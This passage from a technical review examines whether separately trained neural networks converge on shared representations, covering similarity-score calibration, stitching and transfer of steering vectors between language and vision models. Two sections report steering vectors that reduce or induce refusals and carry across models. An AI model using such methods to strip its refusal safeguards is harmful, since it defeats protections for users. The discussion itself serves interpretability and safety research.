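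One of their arguments is that the word "dragon" has similar neighbours in English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of snakes and monsters, even though there are no dragons for these representations to describe. Another is that a shared representation of a word like "hot" may reflect human perception more than a fundamental property of the world, since lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has been in cold water and cold to a hand that has been in hot water.

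These arguments work against a strong reading of the hypothesis. Huh and colleagues also allow a weaker one, in which an "event" is any variable that links observations, whether or not it has physical meaning. Drawings and stories of dragons can then count as events. But under this reading, "reality" means much less than the word suggests. If every image and text came from the same video game, the co-occurrence argument would still hold, and the models would converge on the statistics of the game.

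*Reality and Practice* argues that the mathematics is purely relational. The mathematics compares how representations relate inputs to one another, and the end point it identifies is a statistic of the data. The paper suggests an alternative based on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which models converge on how people currently use words and images together. That practice changes over time, so the point of convergence would too.

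Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, ask what makes an internal state about something. If a horse in poor light produces the same state as a dog, the state could represent dogs, or it could represent both dogs and badly lit horses. Even if two models matched perfectly in how this state relates to all the others, that would not settle which it represents. Landau and Keren argue that the answer depends on how the rest of the system uses the state, and comparisons of representations do not examine that use.

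### Natural abstractions and human data

The dispute matters to people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as intended. The alignment researcher John Wentworth developed a closely related idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that certain high-level concepts summarise the physical world well, and that many different kinds of minds will find roughly the same ones. A typical example is the temperature of a gas, which summarises the motion of countless molecules and can be estimated from any reasonably large part of the gas.

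If this is right, the concepts inside an advanced AI system should resemble human concepts closely enough for people to recognise them. Methods for interpreting one model might then work on others. Some writers go further and hope that a capable model will form an accurate concept of human values just by learning about people. Developers would then only need to find that concept and direct the system towards it.

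The main objection is that all the models in these experiments learned from human data. People built the cameras, chose what to photograph and wrote the captions, and they mostly recorded objects of a size and kind that matter to them. Ramidi and Scharp therefore ask whether the shared structure is universal or only reflects human life on Earth. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that researchers often try to build systems that think like people, which could make models more alike even if other forms of intelligence are possible.

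The agreement is meaningful even though the data share origins. The language models were trained without images and the vision model DINOv2 without text, so whatever they have in common must come from regularities present in both kinds of data. But the experiments cannot show whether a learner with very different senses or interests would also find those regularities. A better test would use data that people had not selected or described, from instruments that record the world at other scales.

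Agreement within the human world might be enough for many purposes, since AI systems operate there. It is not enough to support the hope about human values, because neighbour overlap on Wikipedia images is weak evidence about whether two models have the same concept of fairness or harm, and a system could represent such a concept accurately without acting on it.

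## Does the evidence for convergence survive better measurement?

Part of the evidence holds up under better measurement. Image models and language models match far more than chance in which inputs they represent as broadly similar. They match much less in which inputs they represent as close neighbours, and whether the match still grows with capability depends on the models, the captions and the score. Huh and colleagues' comparison used 1,024 captioned images, ten neighbours per image and the best-matching pair of layers. In 2026, several groups changed these choices and disputed what the results meant.

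Most of the scores they used are sensitive to stretching, so a low value does not rule out a linear map.

### Larger galleries

Ten neighbours among 1,024 images are the nearest 1%. With so few candidates, a photograph of a car may have only one other car to match, and any two reasonably good models will rank it as a neighbour. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the same 1,024 images and captions but searched for their neighbours in larger collections of candidates, or galleries. The two largest galleries held a million captioned Wikipedia images and 15 million captioned web images.

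For the vision model DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, an open language model with 3 billion parameters, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 in the original gallery to 0.008 in the gallery of 15 million. The overlap for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. But the overlap among the nearest 1% of each gallery hardly changed.

An overlap of 0.008 means that only one neighbour in 125 matches, but this is still about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million images, so the two models do share something. Some pairs of models keep agreeing as the gallery grows. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on the nearest neighbour for about 60% of captions at every gallery size up to a million, and two sizes of DINOv2 agreed for 35% to 45% of images. Poor captions don't explain the fall in overlap between images and text. New captions of about 500 words raised the overlap, but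 it still dropped as the gallery grew.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the shared structure is coarse. In a large gallery, the vision model might match a car to another car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car. Shi and colleagues reply that a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances as the gallery grows, so the fall in measured alignment comes at least partly from a change of scale. Koepke and colleagues say much the same about scale, so the two groups disagree less about the measurement than about what counts as convergence.

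The car example is compatible with a linear map. Suppose one network represents each car as (make, 3 × pose) and another as (3 × make, pose), with both properties as numbers. An invertible linear map connects the two. If the gallery contains one other car and many dogs, both networks pick the car as the original car's nearest neighbor. If we add cars until one differs from the original by 1 in make only, and another by 1 in pose only, the first network picks the car with the same pose, at distance 1 instead of 3, and the second picks the car of the same make.

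However, a linear map cannot explain an overlap that keeps falling toward zero. It stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, so inputs that are extremely close in one representation stay close in the other. Shi and colleagues therefore conjecture that the overlap should level off above zero as the gallery grows, and approach zero only if one model separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together. The continuing fall between images and text is thus some evidence against an invertible linear map, although a strong stretch in many dimensions could make the overlap level off at a very low value. Also, if a caption does not mention the car's pose, no map can recover the pose from the caption's representation, though a linear map from images to captions might still exist.

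Another of Koepke and colleagues' results reflects the score more than the models. They gradually added 12 generated images per caption to the gallery. The overlap for ten neighbours fell from 0.119 to 0.012, because images made from the same caption filled one another's neighbour lists while the text model could only list other captions. CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. The researchers treat this fall in overlap as a limitation of the neighbour score.

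### Newer language models

Huh and colleagues found that better language models share more nearest neighbours with vision models. When Koepke and colleagues tested this in a gallery of a million images, the trend disappeared for the ten nearest neighbours but returned for the nearest 1%. Better language models therefore matched vision models more closely on broad similarity, with no visible gain on close neighbours.

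They also returned to the original 1,024 images to test whether the trend continued in newer models. They fitted a straight line relating capability to overlap in the 19 language models from the original study, then used it to predict the overlap of 36 newer ones. When they measured capability with tests of science, arithmetic, general knowledge or logic, the line predicted worse than guessing the newer models' average overlap. The overlap seemed to have levelled off. The line still had some predictive value when they measured capability with two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction, with an R² of 0.30 and 0.49.

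Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, reply that the captions are partly responsible. They compared 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3 on several sets of images. The table gives the correlation between a language model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its neighbour overlap with DINOv3.

| Captions | Correlation |
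|---|---|
| Wikipedia, short and noisy | 0.46 |
| CC3M, short and machine-written | 0.26 |
| DOCCI, long and human-written | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, summarised to a tenth of the length | 0.59 |

The correlation on DOCCI was 0.73 for a science test but was not significant for arithmetic word problems. Herbst and colleagues suggest that vision models share factual knowledge with language models, but not mathematical skill.

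The summaries show that caption length alone does not explain the stronger trend. Caption quality might explain it, but DOCCI also contains different images from the other sets. The two groups' findings can both be right, because Herbst and colleagues calculated one correlation across older and newer models together, which can be strong even if the newest models have levelled off. Neither study includes the much stronger language models released in 2026.

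### Chance agreement in wide and deep networks

The CKA of unrelated representations rises with their width. In a very wide space, unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, so each input's representation is similar only to itself. This happens in both networks, so their kernels look alike. Gröger and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of inputs, CKA can approach 1 as width grows, no matter how weakly the representations are related.

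Depth causes a second problem when researchers report only the best-matching pair of layers. Models with 24 and 32 layers give 768 comparisons, and so 768 opportunities for a lucky match. If the chance scores have an average of μ and a typical spread of σ, the expected maximum of M comparisons is at most

μ + Cσ√(log M)

where C is a constant.

The shuffling test described earlier can correct for both problems. Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle of the captions to every layer, find the highest score again and repeat this hundreds of times. The chance scores then go through the same selection as the real one. If s is the real score and τ is a threshold that chance scores exceed only about 5% of the time, then

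calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ))

Perfect agreement still gives 1, and anything below the threshold gives 0.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the original 1,024 images. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. For a score based on Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. It stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap, whose chance level does not depend on width. A version of CKA that emphasises short distances showed no agreement after calibration.

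Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between inputs. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Koepke and colleagues object to calling the remaining agreement local, because the ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 images capture only broad categories.

The disappearance of the CKA and Procrustes trends is weak evidence about linear maps, because both scores penalise stretching. SVCCA tolerates more stretching, and its trend also disappeared. That is evidence against the idea that larger models become more linearly alike, but it doesn't show how alike they are, since a score can be high without rising as models grow. Fitting an unrestricted linear map to these data couldn't have settled the matter, because some representations had eight times as many dimensions as there were images.

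### Calibrating the best layer

Shi and colleagues argue that calibration itself may have removed the CKA trend. They start from an exact formula for the average CKA of shuffled pairs:

chance CKA = √(D_X · D_Y) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of inputs and D is a layer's effective number of dimensions, which is low if a few directions hold most of the variance. Two layers with 200 equally variable directions have a chance CKA of 0.2 on 1,001 inputs. If one direction dominated each layer, the chance CKA would be about 0.001.

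When researchers calibrate the maximum score over layers, the threshold is close to the chance score of the layers with the most effective dimensions, but the real score may peak in other layers. Suppose a small model has a maximum score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.20, while a large model has 0.50 and 0.40. Their calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.17, so the small model now ranks higher. But if both maximum scores come from layers whose own threshold is only 0.10, calibrating those layers alone would give 0.33 and 0.44, and the large model would still rank higher.

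Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA across layers, averaged over vision models.

| Family | Parameters | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
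| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

After calibration, the trend remained only in Pythia, where CKA grew faster than the threshold. But when the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the language model, the trend kept its sign after calibration in all four model families. They conclude that whether representations converge by global measures is still an open question.

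This is a good reason not to treat the trend's disappearance as established, but it doesn't show that the original trend was real. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Calibrating every pair of layers before choosing the highest score also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, which the researchers had predicted would not happen. Calibration still works for its main purpose, testing whether two models agree more than they would by chance, but using the calibrated scores to rank models of different sizes is a problem.

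The trends also depend on whether extreme activations are limited before models are compared, as Huh and colleagues did. With this step, the middle layers of BLOOMZ had size trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, after subtracting the chance score. When Shi and colleagues instead only scaled each vector to length 1, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. So although the neighbour trend survived calibration, it can reverse when the preprocessing changes.

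### Shared links and different distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* raises another objection to the Aristotelian conclusion. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. When the two give different results, the cause could be either the difference in scale or the difference in how they treat distances.

To separate them, the paper introduces a global score that does not compare distances. For each model, it builds a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that joins all the inputs with the smallest total length. A tree for 1,024 inputs has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After calibration, this share was above chance for all 204 pairs and generally increased with model size. The paper concludes that global relations converge too.

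Shi and colleagues point out that every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour. In their own comparison of 136 pairs of models, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. There were usually more of the other shared links, which join separate clusters, than expected by chance, but the researchers could not establish that their number grew with model size. The tree score is therefore mostly another measure of nearest neighbours, which fits its correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs.

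*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* also tests distances directly. After putting both models on a common scale, it gives each shared link a weight of

exp(−abs(log(d_X/d_Y))/t)

where d_X and d_Y are the link's lengths in the two models and t sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.39 for t = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 for t = 0.01. At these two settings, neighbour overlap kept 39% and 6% of its unweighted value, and the tree score kept 35% and 5.5%.

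Some decline is inevitable, because the weights can only lower a score. Scores also grew less with model size, for both neighbours and trees, which is more informative than the decline itself. The same happened with videos and text. Larger models thus show little sign of approaching the agreement on distances that Huh and colleagues' idealised argument predicts.

The two models differ in which pairs are farther apart. Shi and colleagues tested whether one model might compress the other's long distances while keeping all the distances in the same order. They predicted one model's squared distances from the other's, and replacing a straight line with the best increasing curve explained only about another 0.1% of the mismatch. A linear map could also change the order of the distances, because it can stretch some directions more than others.

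### Agreement within a modality

On the Wikipedia images, Herbst and colleagues found a maximum overlap of 0.143 between the vision model DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B. For comparison, two vision models reached 0.538, and two language models reached about 0.5.

Better captions narrowed the gap. On DOCCI and COCO, another set with human-written captions, overlap between vision models and text models exceeded 0.3. This was higher than the overlap between CLIP's own image and text representations, even though CLIP learned from images and captions together, but still well below the overlap between models of the same modality.

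Part of the remaining gap may come from what the captions omit. Koepke and colleagues tried to separate missing information from differences in how the models organise it by generating captions for ImageNet photographs, the longest of which ran to 1,000 words or more. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of inputs by distance in each model and correlates the two rankings. Agreement between images and text stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words, when it was 51% to 58% of the agreement between vision models. With CKA, it reached 83% to 92% of the agreement between vision models.

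They infer that both kinds of model represent fine detail but arrange it differently. However, even a long caption leaves out details, and averaging its token vectors may blur the ones it includes. Some of the disagreement also lies between categories. Among images of the same class, RSA between images and text reached 77% to 85% of the level for vision models, a larger share than for the whole data set.

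Another analysis kept only the directions with the most variance in each representation. RSA between images and text peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. It barely fell for two models of the same modality, so the extra directions are not just noise. Image and text models might hold different information in these directions, or they might hold the same information but scale it differently. A linear map could correct only the difference in scaling. Herbst and colleagues found that neighbour overlap needed about 100 directions, so the models share more than three.

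They also found that the final layers never gave the best match between an image model and a language model. The linear identifiability theorem applies to final layers, so it does not explain the agreement between the layers that match best.

### Linear maps that these scores miss

Shi and colleagues showed that distances between points can differ across two representations even when a linear map relates them. They trained linear autoencoders, which compress an input with one matrix and reconstruct it with another. As in the two-layer linear networks discussed earlier, the second matrix can undo any invertible linear change to the compressed representation.

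With no penalty on the weights, none of the 48 pairs of training runs at any sample size met the researchers' preset limits for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA, and more data did not help. But with at least 4,096 training examples, the two representations in each pair reliably spanned nearly the same subspace on the test inputs, so an invertible linear map could nearly turn one into the other. Adding a penalty on the weights made the runs agree on neighbours, distances and CKA too.

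Ordinary networks may not differ this much. The researchers trained image classifiers on 250,000 images without a weight penalty and, contrary to their prediction, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours within the preset limit. The autoencoders show that a linear map can hide differences between networks, but not how large those differences usually are.

In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) compared Pythia, a transformer, with Mamba, a language model that carries a compressed summary of the text forward instead of using attention. In Pythia, one direction holds a large share of the variance, whereas Mamba spreads it more evenly. To make the score tolerate stretching, they whitened both representations before computing CKA, rescaling them so that every direction has equal variance. If a linear map connects two representations and we whiten both on the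 same inputs, they can differ only by a rotation, so CKA is 1.

The whitened representations still differed considerably on general text. They were much more alike on sentences about a single kind of fact, such as people's occupations, and the two models also shared many neighbours among individual tokens. Linear maps can change neighbour overlap, as the stretched triangle showed, although Ben-Artzy and Schwartz describe it as unaffected by them. The smaller sets of sentences may also have raised CKA by chance.

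The result on general text is better evidence against full linear equivalence than a low ordinary CKA would be. But it has the same weakness as CCA, because the models could differ mostly in directions that account for little of the variance. A linear regression from one model's representations to the other's, scored on held-out text, would help show whether they do.

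## How far does a linear map carry information and control from one model to another?

A practical way to test whether two models' representations agree linearly is to fit a linear map between them on some inputs, then use it on others to read information out of the second model or change what it does. Linear maps between language models pass this test surprisingly often, and can even be used to control which words a model produces. But they work well only on the kinds of input they were fitted on, and they leave much of each model's representation unexplained.

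### Stitched networks

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced stitching, which joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another. The stitching layer was a set of linear filters, trained to minimise the combined network's classification loss. Some early layers of a network trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, were compatible with the upper layers of AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier.

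Lenc and Vedaldi also found that the linear map that best matches a representation may not best preserve its function. They trained linear maps to undo the effect of turning an image upside down. From the third convolutional layer on, maps trained to reproduce the original activations came closer to them than maps trained on the classification loss did, but led to far more classification errors. Presumably, the upper layers depend on some directions in activation space much more than on others.

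*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* measured how much error stitching adds in later networks. Joining CIFAR-10 classifiers that differed only in their random starts added at most about 3 percentage points. Joining an ImageNet network trained with labels to one trained without them added up to about 5. Using an untrained network for the lower layers gave much worse results, especially at later layers, so the stitching layer alone could not explain the trained networks' low error. Lower layers from a network trained on more data improved a weaker network, an effect that a symmetric score such as CKA cannot detect.

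However, a successful stitch does not prove that two networks represent the same information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched models trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data into classifiers of handwritten digits or ImageNet photographs, and found that even clustered random noise worked.

Suppose a source replaces every image of a given digit with the same random vector, and the ten vectors are linearly independent. A linear map can send them to any ten vectors, including ten that the receiving network's upper layers classify as 0 to 9. The stitched network would then be perfectly accurate, although the source keeps only which digit each image shows.

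*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that training stitching layers on labels or outputs can overstate the similarity between models, while matching activations directly can understate it by ignoring which directions the later layers use. The paper proposes training the stitched network to reproduce the receiving network's activations in the layers above the join. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests also stitching from a randomly initialised network to estimate how much the stitching layer learns by itself.

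### A rotation between word vectors

In 2022, Moschella and colleagues used relative representations, which don't require fitting a map. A relative representation lists an input's cosine similarities to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. If two networks' representations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, each input has the same list in both, so a classifier trained on one network's lists also works on the other's.

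Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether networks also differ mainly by a rotation in how their hidden layers affect their outputs. Suppose we add a small vector δ to the representation at some hidden layer. The final representation then changes by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how fast each entry of the final representation changes with each entry of the hidden one. A word's score is the inner product of the final representation with the word's unembedding u, leaving aside the final normalisation, so the score changes by about

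u·(Jδ) = (Jᵀu)·δ

The vector v = Jᵀu is the word's output-sensitivity vector at that layer. For example, if J has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1) and u is (1, 0), then v is (1, 2). Adding 0.1 to the first entry of the hidden representation raises the score by 0.1, and adding 0.1 to the second entry raises it by 0.2. Of all additions of a given size, the one that points along v raises the score most.

J varies with the text, so Murphy and Brostow averaged it over many passages and included effects on later positions as well as the current one. They then compared the vectors of 1,456 words across 23 language models from five families, using a version of CKA that corrects for chance. For pairs of models from different families, CKA rose from 0.50 at the first block of layers to 0.78 in late layers. Shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002.

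Part of this agreement comes from the unembeddings, which had a CKA of 0.64 without any Jacobian. Replacing the trained layers with random ones while keeping the trained unembeddings still gave a CKA of 0.57, so the trained layers add to the agreement but don't create most of it.

Murphy and Brostow tested control on 56 ordered pairs of models from different families. For each pair, they fitted an orthogonal Procrustes map on the vectors of 6,000 words, then applied it to those of 300 words that shared no stem with the first set. They added each rotated vector to the receiving model's hidden representations, a technique called steering. In the middle layers, steering boosted the intended word more than any other of 2,500 candidates for 95.5% of words. The figure was 91.7% with an unrestricted linear map and 98.2% with the receiving model's own vectors.

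A harder test is whether the rotated vector has the same side effects as the receiver's own vector. Steering a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, for instance. For each map, the researchers correlated the transferred vector's effects on all the other words' probabilities with those of the receiver's own vector. In late layers, the rank correlation was 0.72 for the rotation and 0.78 for the unrestricted linear map. Their headline result, that a rotation recovers 92% of the best linear map's steering effect, is the ratio of these two correlations, so it doesn't mean that the rotation reproduces 92% of what the receiver's own vector does.

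Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in scale. Rescaling each model's vectors to have nearly equal variance in every direction, then rotating and scaling them to match the receiver, raises the correlation from 0.72 to 0.77. The best linear map between two models is therefore close to a rotation combined with a stretch that can be computed from each model separately.

### Why a rotation might be enough

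The linear identifiability theorem allows any invertible linear map, so it does not explain why a rotation works so well. Murphy and Brostow show that part of the reason is normalisation, the step in which most language models divide a hidden vector by its length before using it. The next layer's weights cannot undo a stretch applied before this step. Suppose we multiply the first coordinate by 3, normalise, and then divide the first coordinate by 3. Compared with normalising alone, (1, 0) ends up a third as long, (1, 1) ends up about 45% as long, and (0, 1) is unchanged, so no single matrix can correct all three.

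Each model's angles are therefore a property of the function it computes, at least in networks of this kind. Two separately trained models could still have completely different angles. To explain why they don't, Murphy and Brostow conjecture that both models recover the same relations among concepts, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts, but leave testing this to future work.

### Control across images and text

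Murphy and Brostow also studied image classifiers that never saw text. They used 19 vision transformers trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 numbered classes. They computed a sensitivity vector for each class and paired it with a language model's vector for the class's name. They then fitted a rotation on just under 600 classes, leaving out the 120 test classes and their close relatives.

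Adding a language model's rotated vector to every patch of a photograph raised the intended class's score relative to the others by 3.10 on average, which multiplies its odds by about 20. A rotation fitted on shuffled pairs raised the relative score by 0.06. Steering also worked from image classifiers to language models, and the average effect was positive in both directions for all 437 pairs.

But the classifiers' own vectors raised the score by 13.5, so the language models' vectors had only 23% of that effect. The figure was 20% in the other direction. About two thirds of the gain also went to similar classes, and the intended class gained more than all its closest relatives in only 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. An unrestricted linear map did only slightly better than the rotation. These results fit the earlier evidence that image and language models agree more on broad categories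 than on fine distinctions.

Steering was more precise in Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images. When the researchers added the rotated difference between "elephant" and "dog" to one half of a picture of two dogs, the model reported an elephant in that half. Across many such pairs of objects, the model reported the new object only in the steered half in 92% of tests. But Qwen3-VL learned from images and text together, so this is weaker evidence of independent convergence. In a related test on whole images, the sensitivity vectors succeeded 87% of the time. Rotated vectors from GloVe, an older method based on how often words occur together, succeeded 51% of the time, so much of the shared structure is already present in simple word statistics.

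DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without labels, are exceptions to this agreement. The class vectors of a linear classifier trained on top of each network agreed with the language models' class vectors less than they did when the layers underneath were random. But the networks' ordinary activations did agree with the language models. Two networks can therefore represent similar relations among objects even if those representations affect their outputs differently.

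### Moving steering vectors between language models

Researchers usually build a steering vector v by subtracting a model's average representation of one set of prompts from its average representation of another. If a second model represents each prompt as Ah + c, where h is the first model's representation and A is a linear map, then c cancels in the subtraction and the second model's steering vector is Av.

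Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed that a linear map plus a constant shift c approximately connects models that share a tokenizer and training data. They fitted maps between the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 on general text rather than on examples of the behaviour they wanted to control. Vectors that reduce refusals of harmful requests had about the same effect after transfer in either direction as vectors built in the receiving model. The refusal scores came from only 15 samples at each steering strength. Bello and colleagues also added c to the transferred vectors, which their hypothesis gives no reason to do.

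Transfer between the same two models worked badly on another task. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) tested steering vectors for particular languages. The smaller model's own vectors reached 31% accuracy on the Bulgarian task and 42% on the Czech one, while vectors transferred from the larger model reached 1% and 2%. Vectors for languages that were more common in a large sample of web text transferred better, which suggests that the amount of relevant data matters.

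Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, studied this dependence directly. They fitted linear maps between all 110 ordered pairs of 11 language models, which came from five families and ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. One vector they carried made models refuse harmless requests. Another scored the candidate answers to multiple-choice questions. The measure of success was recovery:

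recovery = (effect of carried vector − effect of none) / (effect of receiver's own vector − effect of none)

The table shows how recovery depended on the prompts used to fit the map. ARC and TruthfulQA are sets of multiple-choice questions. A negative value means the receiving model answered less accurately with the carried vector than without it.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA |
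|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |
| Ordinary questions from nine subjects | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| The same, plus task prompts from other data sets | 88% | 73% | 82% |
| The same, plus task prompts from the tested data sets | 102% | 88% | 98% |

For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to raise recovery from 54% to 102%. Random vectors recovered at most 1%. This control matters because Armstrong and colleagues describe an earlier study by Syed in which random directions changed behaviour about as much as the transferred one did.

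The 54% may be better evidence of a shared mechanism than the 102%, because a map fitted on both harmful and harmless prompts can learn how the receiving model separates them, and that separation is the receiving model's own refusal vector. Any two models that tell harmful from harmless prompts might then show good transfer, even if their representations had little else in common. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a refusal vector built in the receiving model from the same 32 prompts works nearly as well as the transferred one.

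The results for multiple-choice questions are harder to explain this way. The task prompts did not say which answers were correct, so the researchers could not build a useful ARC vector in the receiving model. The information about which direction marks a correct answer had to come from the first model.

Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on isolated words and used it to carry vectors for personality traits from one model to another. The carried vectors had 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors.

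### Why the fitting data matter

A linear regression can't learn how to map a direction in which its data never vary. Armstrong and colleagues used ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on large entries in the map. Along each main axis of the first model's data, the penalty multiplies the map by s/(s + λ), where s is the total squared variation along that axis. The map therefore keeps 90% of a vector's length along an axis where s is 9λ, and none of it where s is 0.

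They call the share of a vector's length that survives this shrinking its coverage, c. If a linear map with random noise connects the two models on the relevant prompts, the angle θ between the expected carried vector and the expected native one satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. Ordinary questions gave the refusal vector a coverage of 0.88, and task prompts raised it to 0.995. With κ = 1, the largest possible angle falls from about 28° to 6°.

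How well the fitting data covers a task depends on more than topic. The ordinary questions in that data included 600 from ARC, but recovery on ARC was only 16%. The vector for correct answers is meant for a question followed by a candidate answer, and the fitting data contained only questions.

This explains why earlier maps between models failed on new subjects. Maps fitted on one subject had an average R² of 0.48 on held-out prompts from that subject and −1.94 on the other eight. A negative value means the map predicted worse than a constant would. But a single map fitted on all nine subjects reached 0.47, about as good as the nine specialised maps. Failure on new subjects is therefore not good evidence against a linear relation between two models, since the fitting data may not have determined the map for those subjects.

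### Translating embeddings without matching texts

All the maps so far needed pairs, such as two models' representations of the same prompt. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement for text embeddings, the vectors that search systems use to compare documents. Its method, vec2vec, trains a translator on a million embeddings from each of two models, computed on different texts, so that another network cannot distinguish translated embeddings from real ones. Training also pushes the translator to recover the original embedding after translating it to the other model and back, and to roughly preserve the inner products between embeddings.

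The method relies on the two clouds of embeddings having similar, irregular shapes. If both clouds were perfect spheres, every rotation would fit equally well, and there would be no way to tell which one matched the texts correctly.

Jha and colleagues tested all 20 ordered pairs of five text models. The translated embedding was closer to the correct one than to any of 8,191 others in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair. In six pairs, the embeddings were already so similar that the correct one was closest at least 99% of the time without translation. The other 14 pairs are much better evidence, because their success rate without translation was about zero.

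The average cosine similarity between translated and correct embeddings ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, but a high average can occur even when few translations match the right embedding. For translation from the model GTR to the model E5, the average was 0.83 with both vec2vec and a standard matching method, yet the correct embedding was the nearest one 84% of the time with vec2vec and almost never with the standard method. E5 embeddings are probably so similar to one another that even a wrong match gets a high score.

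Performance also depended on the texts. The researchers trained vec2vec on questions and passages from Wikipedia. When they tested it on medical records, the success rate for the same pair fell to 1%, while cosine similarity barely changed. Other pairs did better, and for two of them vec2vec still found the correct record every time. Even partial success matters for privacy, because someone who obtained only a database of embeddings could translate them and infer what the documents were about.

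vec2vec is not direct evidence of a linear relation, because its translator is a nonlinear network. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) pursues the same kind of alignment with linear transformations.

### What a good map leaves out

The map that Armstrong and colleagues fitted on all nine subjects explained slightly less than half of the variation in the second model's representations. A nonlinear map raised R² by only 0.05, so nonlinearity does not seem to account for much of the rest. Some of the rest may be information that only one model has, and some may come from having too few prompts to fit a map between spaces with thousands of dimensions. Adding a few task prompts still made refusal transfer almost perfectly, which shows that little of a representation has to match for one kind of control to carry over.

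Good prediction does not guarantee control either. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, trained small nonlinear networks to translate hidden representations of questions between language models. For three pairs of models that generate text one token at a time, the translation was closer to the correct question than to any of 19 others in 45% to 50% of cases, compared with 5% by chance. For a fourth pair, translating into the encoder of FLAN-T5, the match rate was at chance.

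Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the translated representations into the receiving models as they generated text, and checked whether the text resembled the original question more than any of the others. It did in 23.3% of trials from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, and in none when the inserted representation came from the wrong question. It never did in the two pairs where Mistral-7B was the receiver, although translation had been just as accurate. Even in the successful trials, the text matched the question only loosely. For example, given the representation of a question about the square of 9, Phi-3-mini produced text about the area of a triangle.

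Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that transfer depends on architecture, but the study ran only 30 trials per pair, and its one positive result was barely significant. Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B also differ in size and in whether they were trained to follow instructions. More importantly, the study did not insert Mistral's own representation of each question. If that had also failed, the problem would be the insertion method, not the translation.

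Murphy and Brostow's experiments with video classifiers suggest that transfer can work between different architectures. One model used only convolutions and the others were transformers, yet a single rotation transferred control between them in both directions, about 98% as effectively as the best linear map. But all the classifiers had learned the same set of actions, which makes agreement easier than between language models trained on different text.

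## Do shared representations mean shared neurons and circuits?

Networks that share representations up to a linear map don't necessarily share neurons or circuits. A linear map can turn each neuron of one network into a mixture of many neurons in another. Suppose a layer has 1,024 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and a second network has a rotated copy of that layer, with each original neuron spread evenly over all 1,024 of the new layer's neurons. A linear map converts one layer's activations exactly into the other's, but no neuron in one has a correlation above about 0.03 with any neuron in the other. A linear match at one layer is also weak evidence that the two networks computed that layer by the same steps.

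However, the differences between real networks may not be arbitrary rotations. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating a layer's activations just before ReLU changes what the network computes. Training might therefore favour particular neurons as well as particular subspaces.

### Matching neurons across training runs

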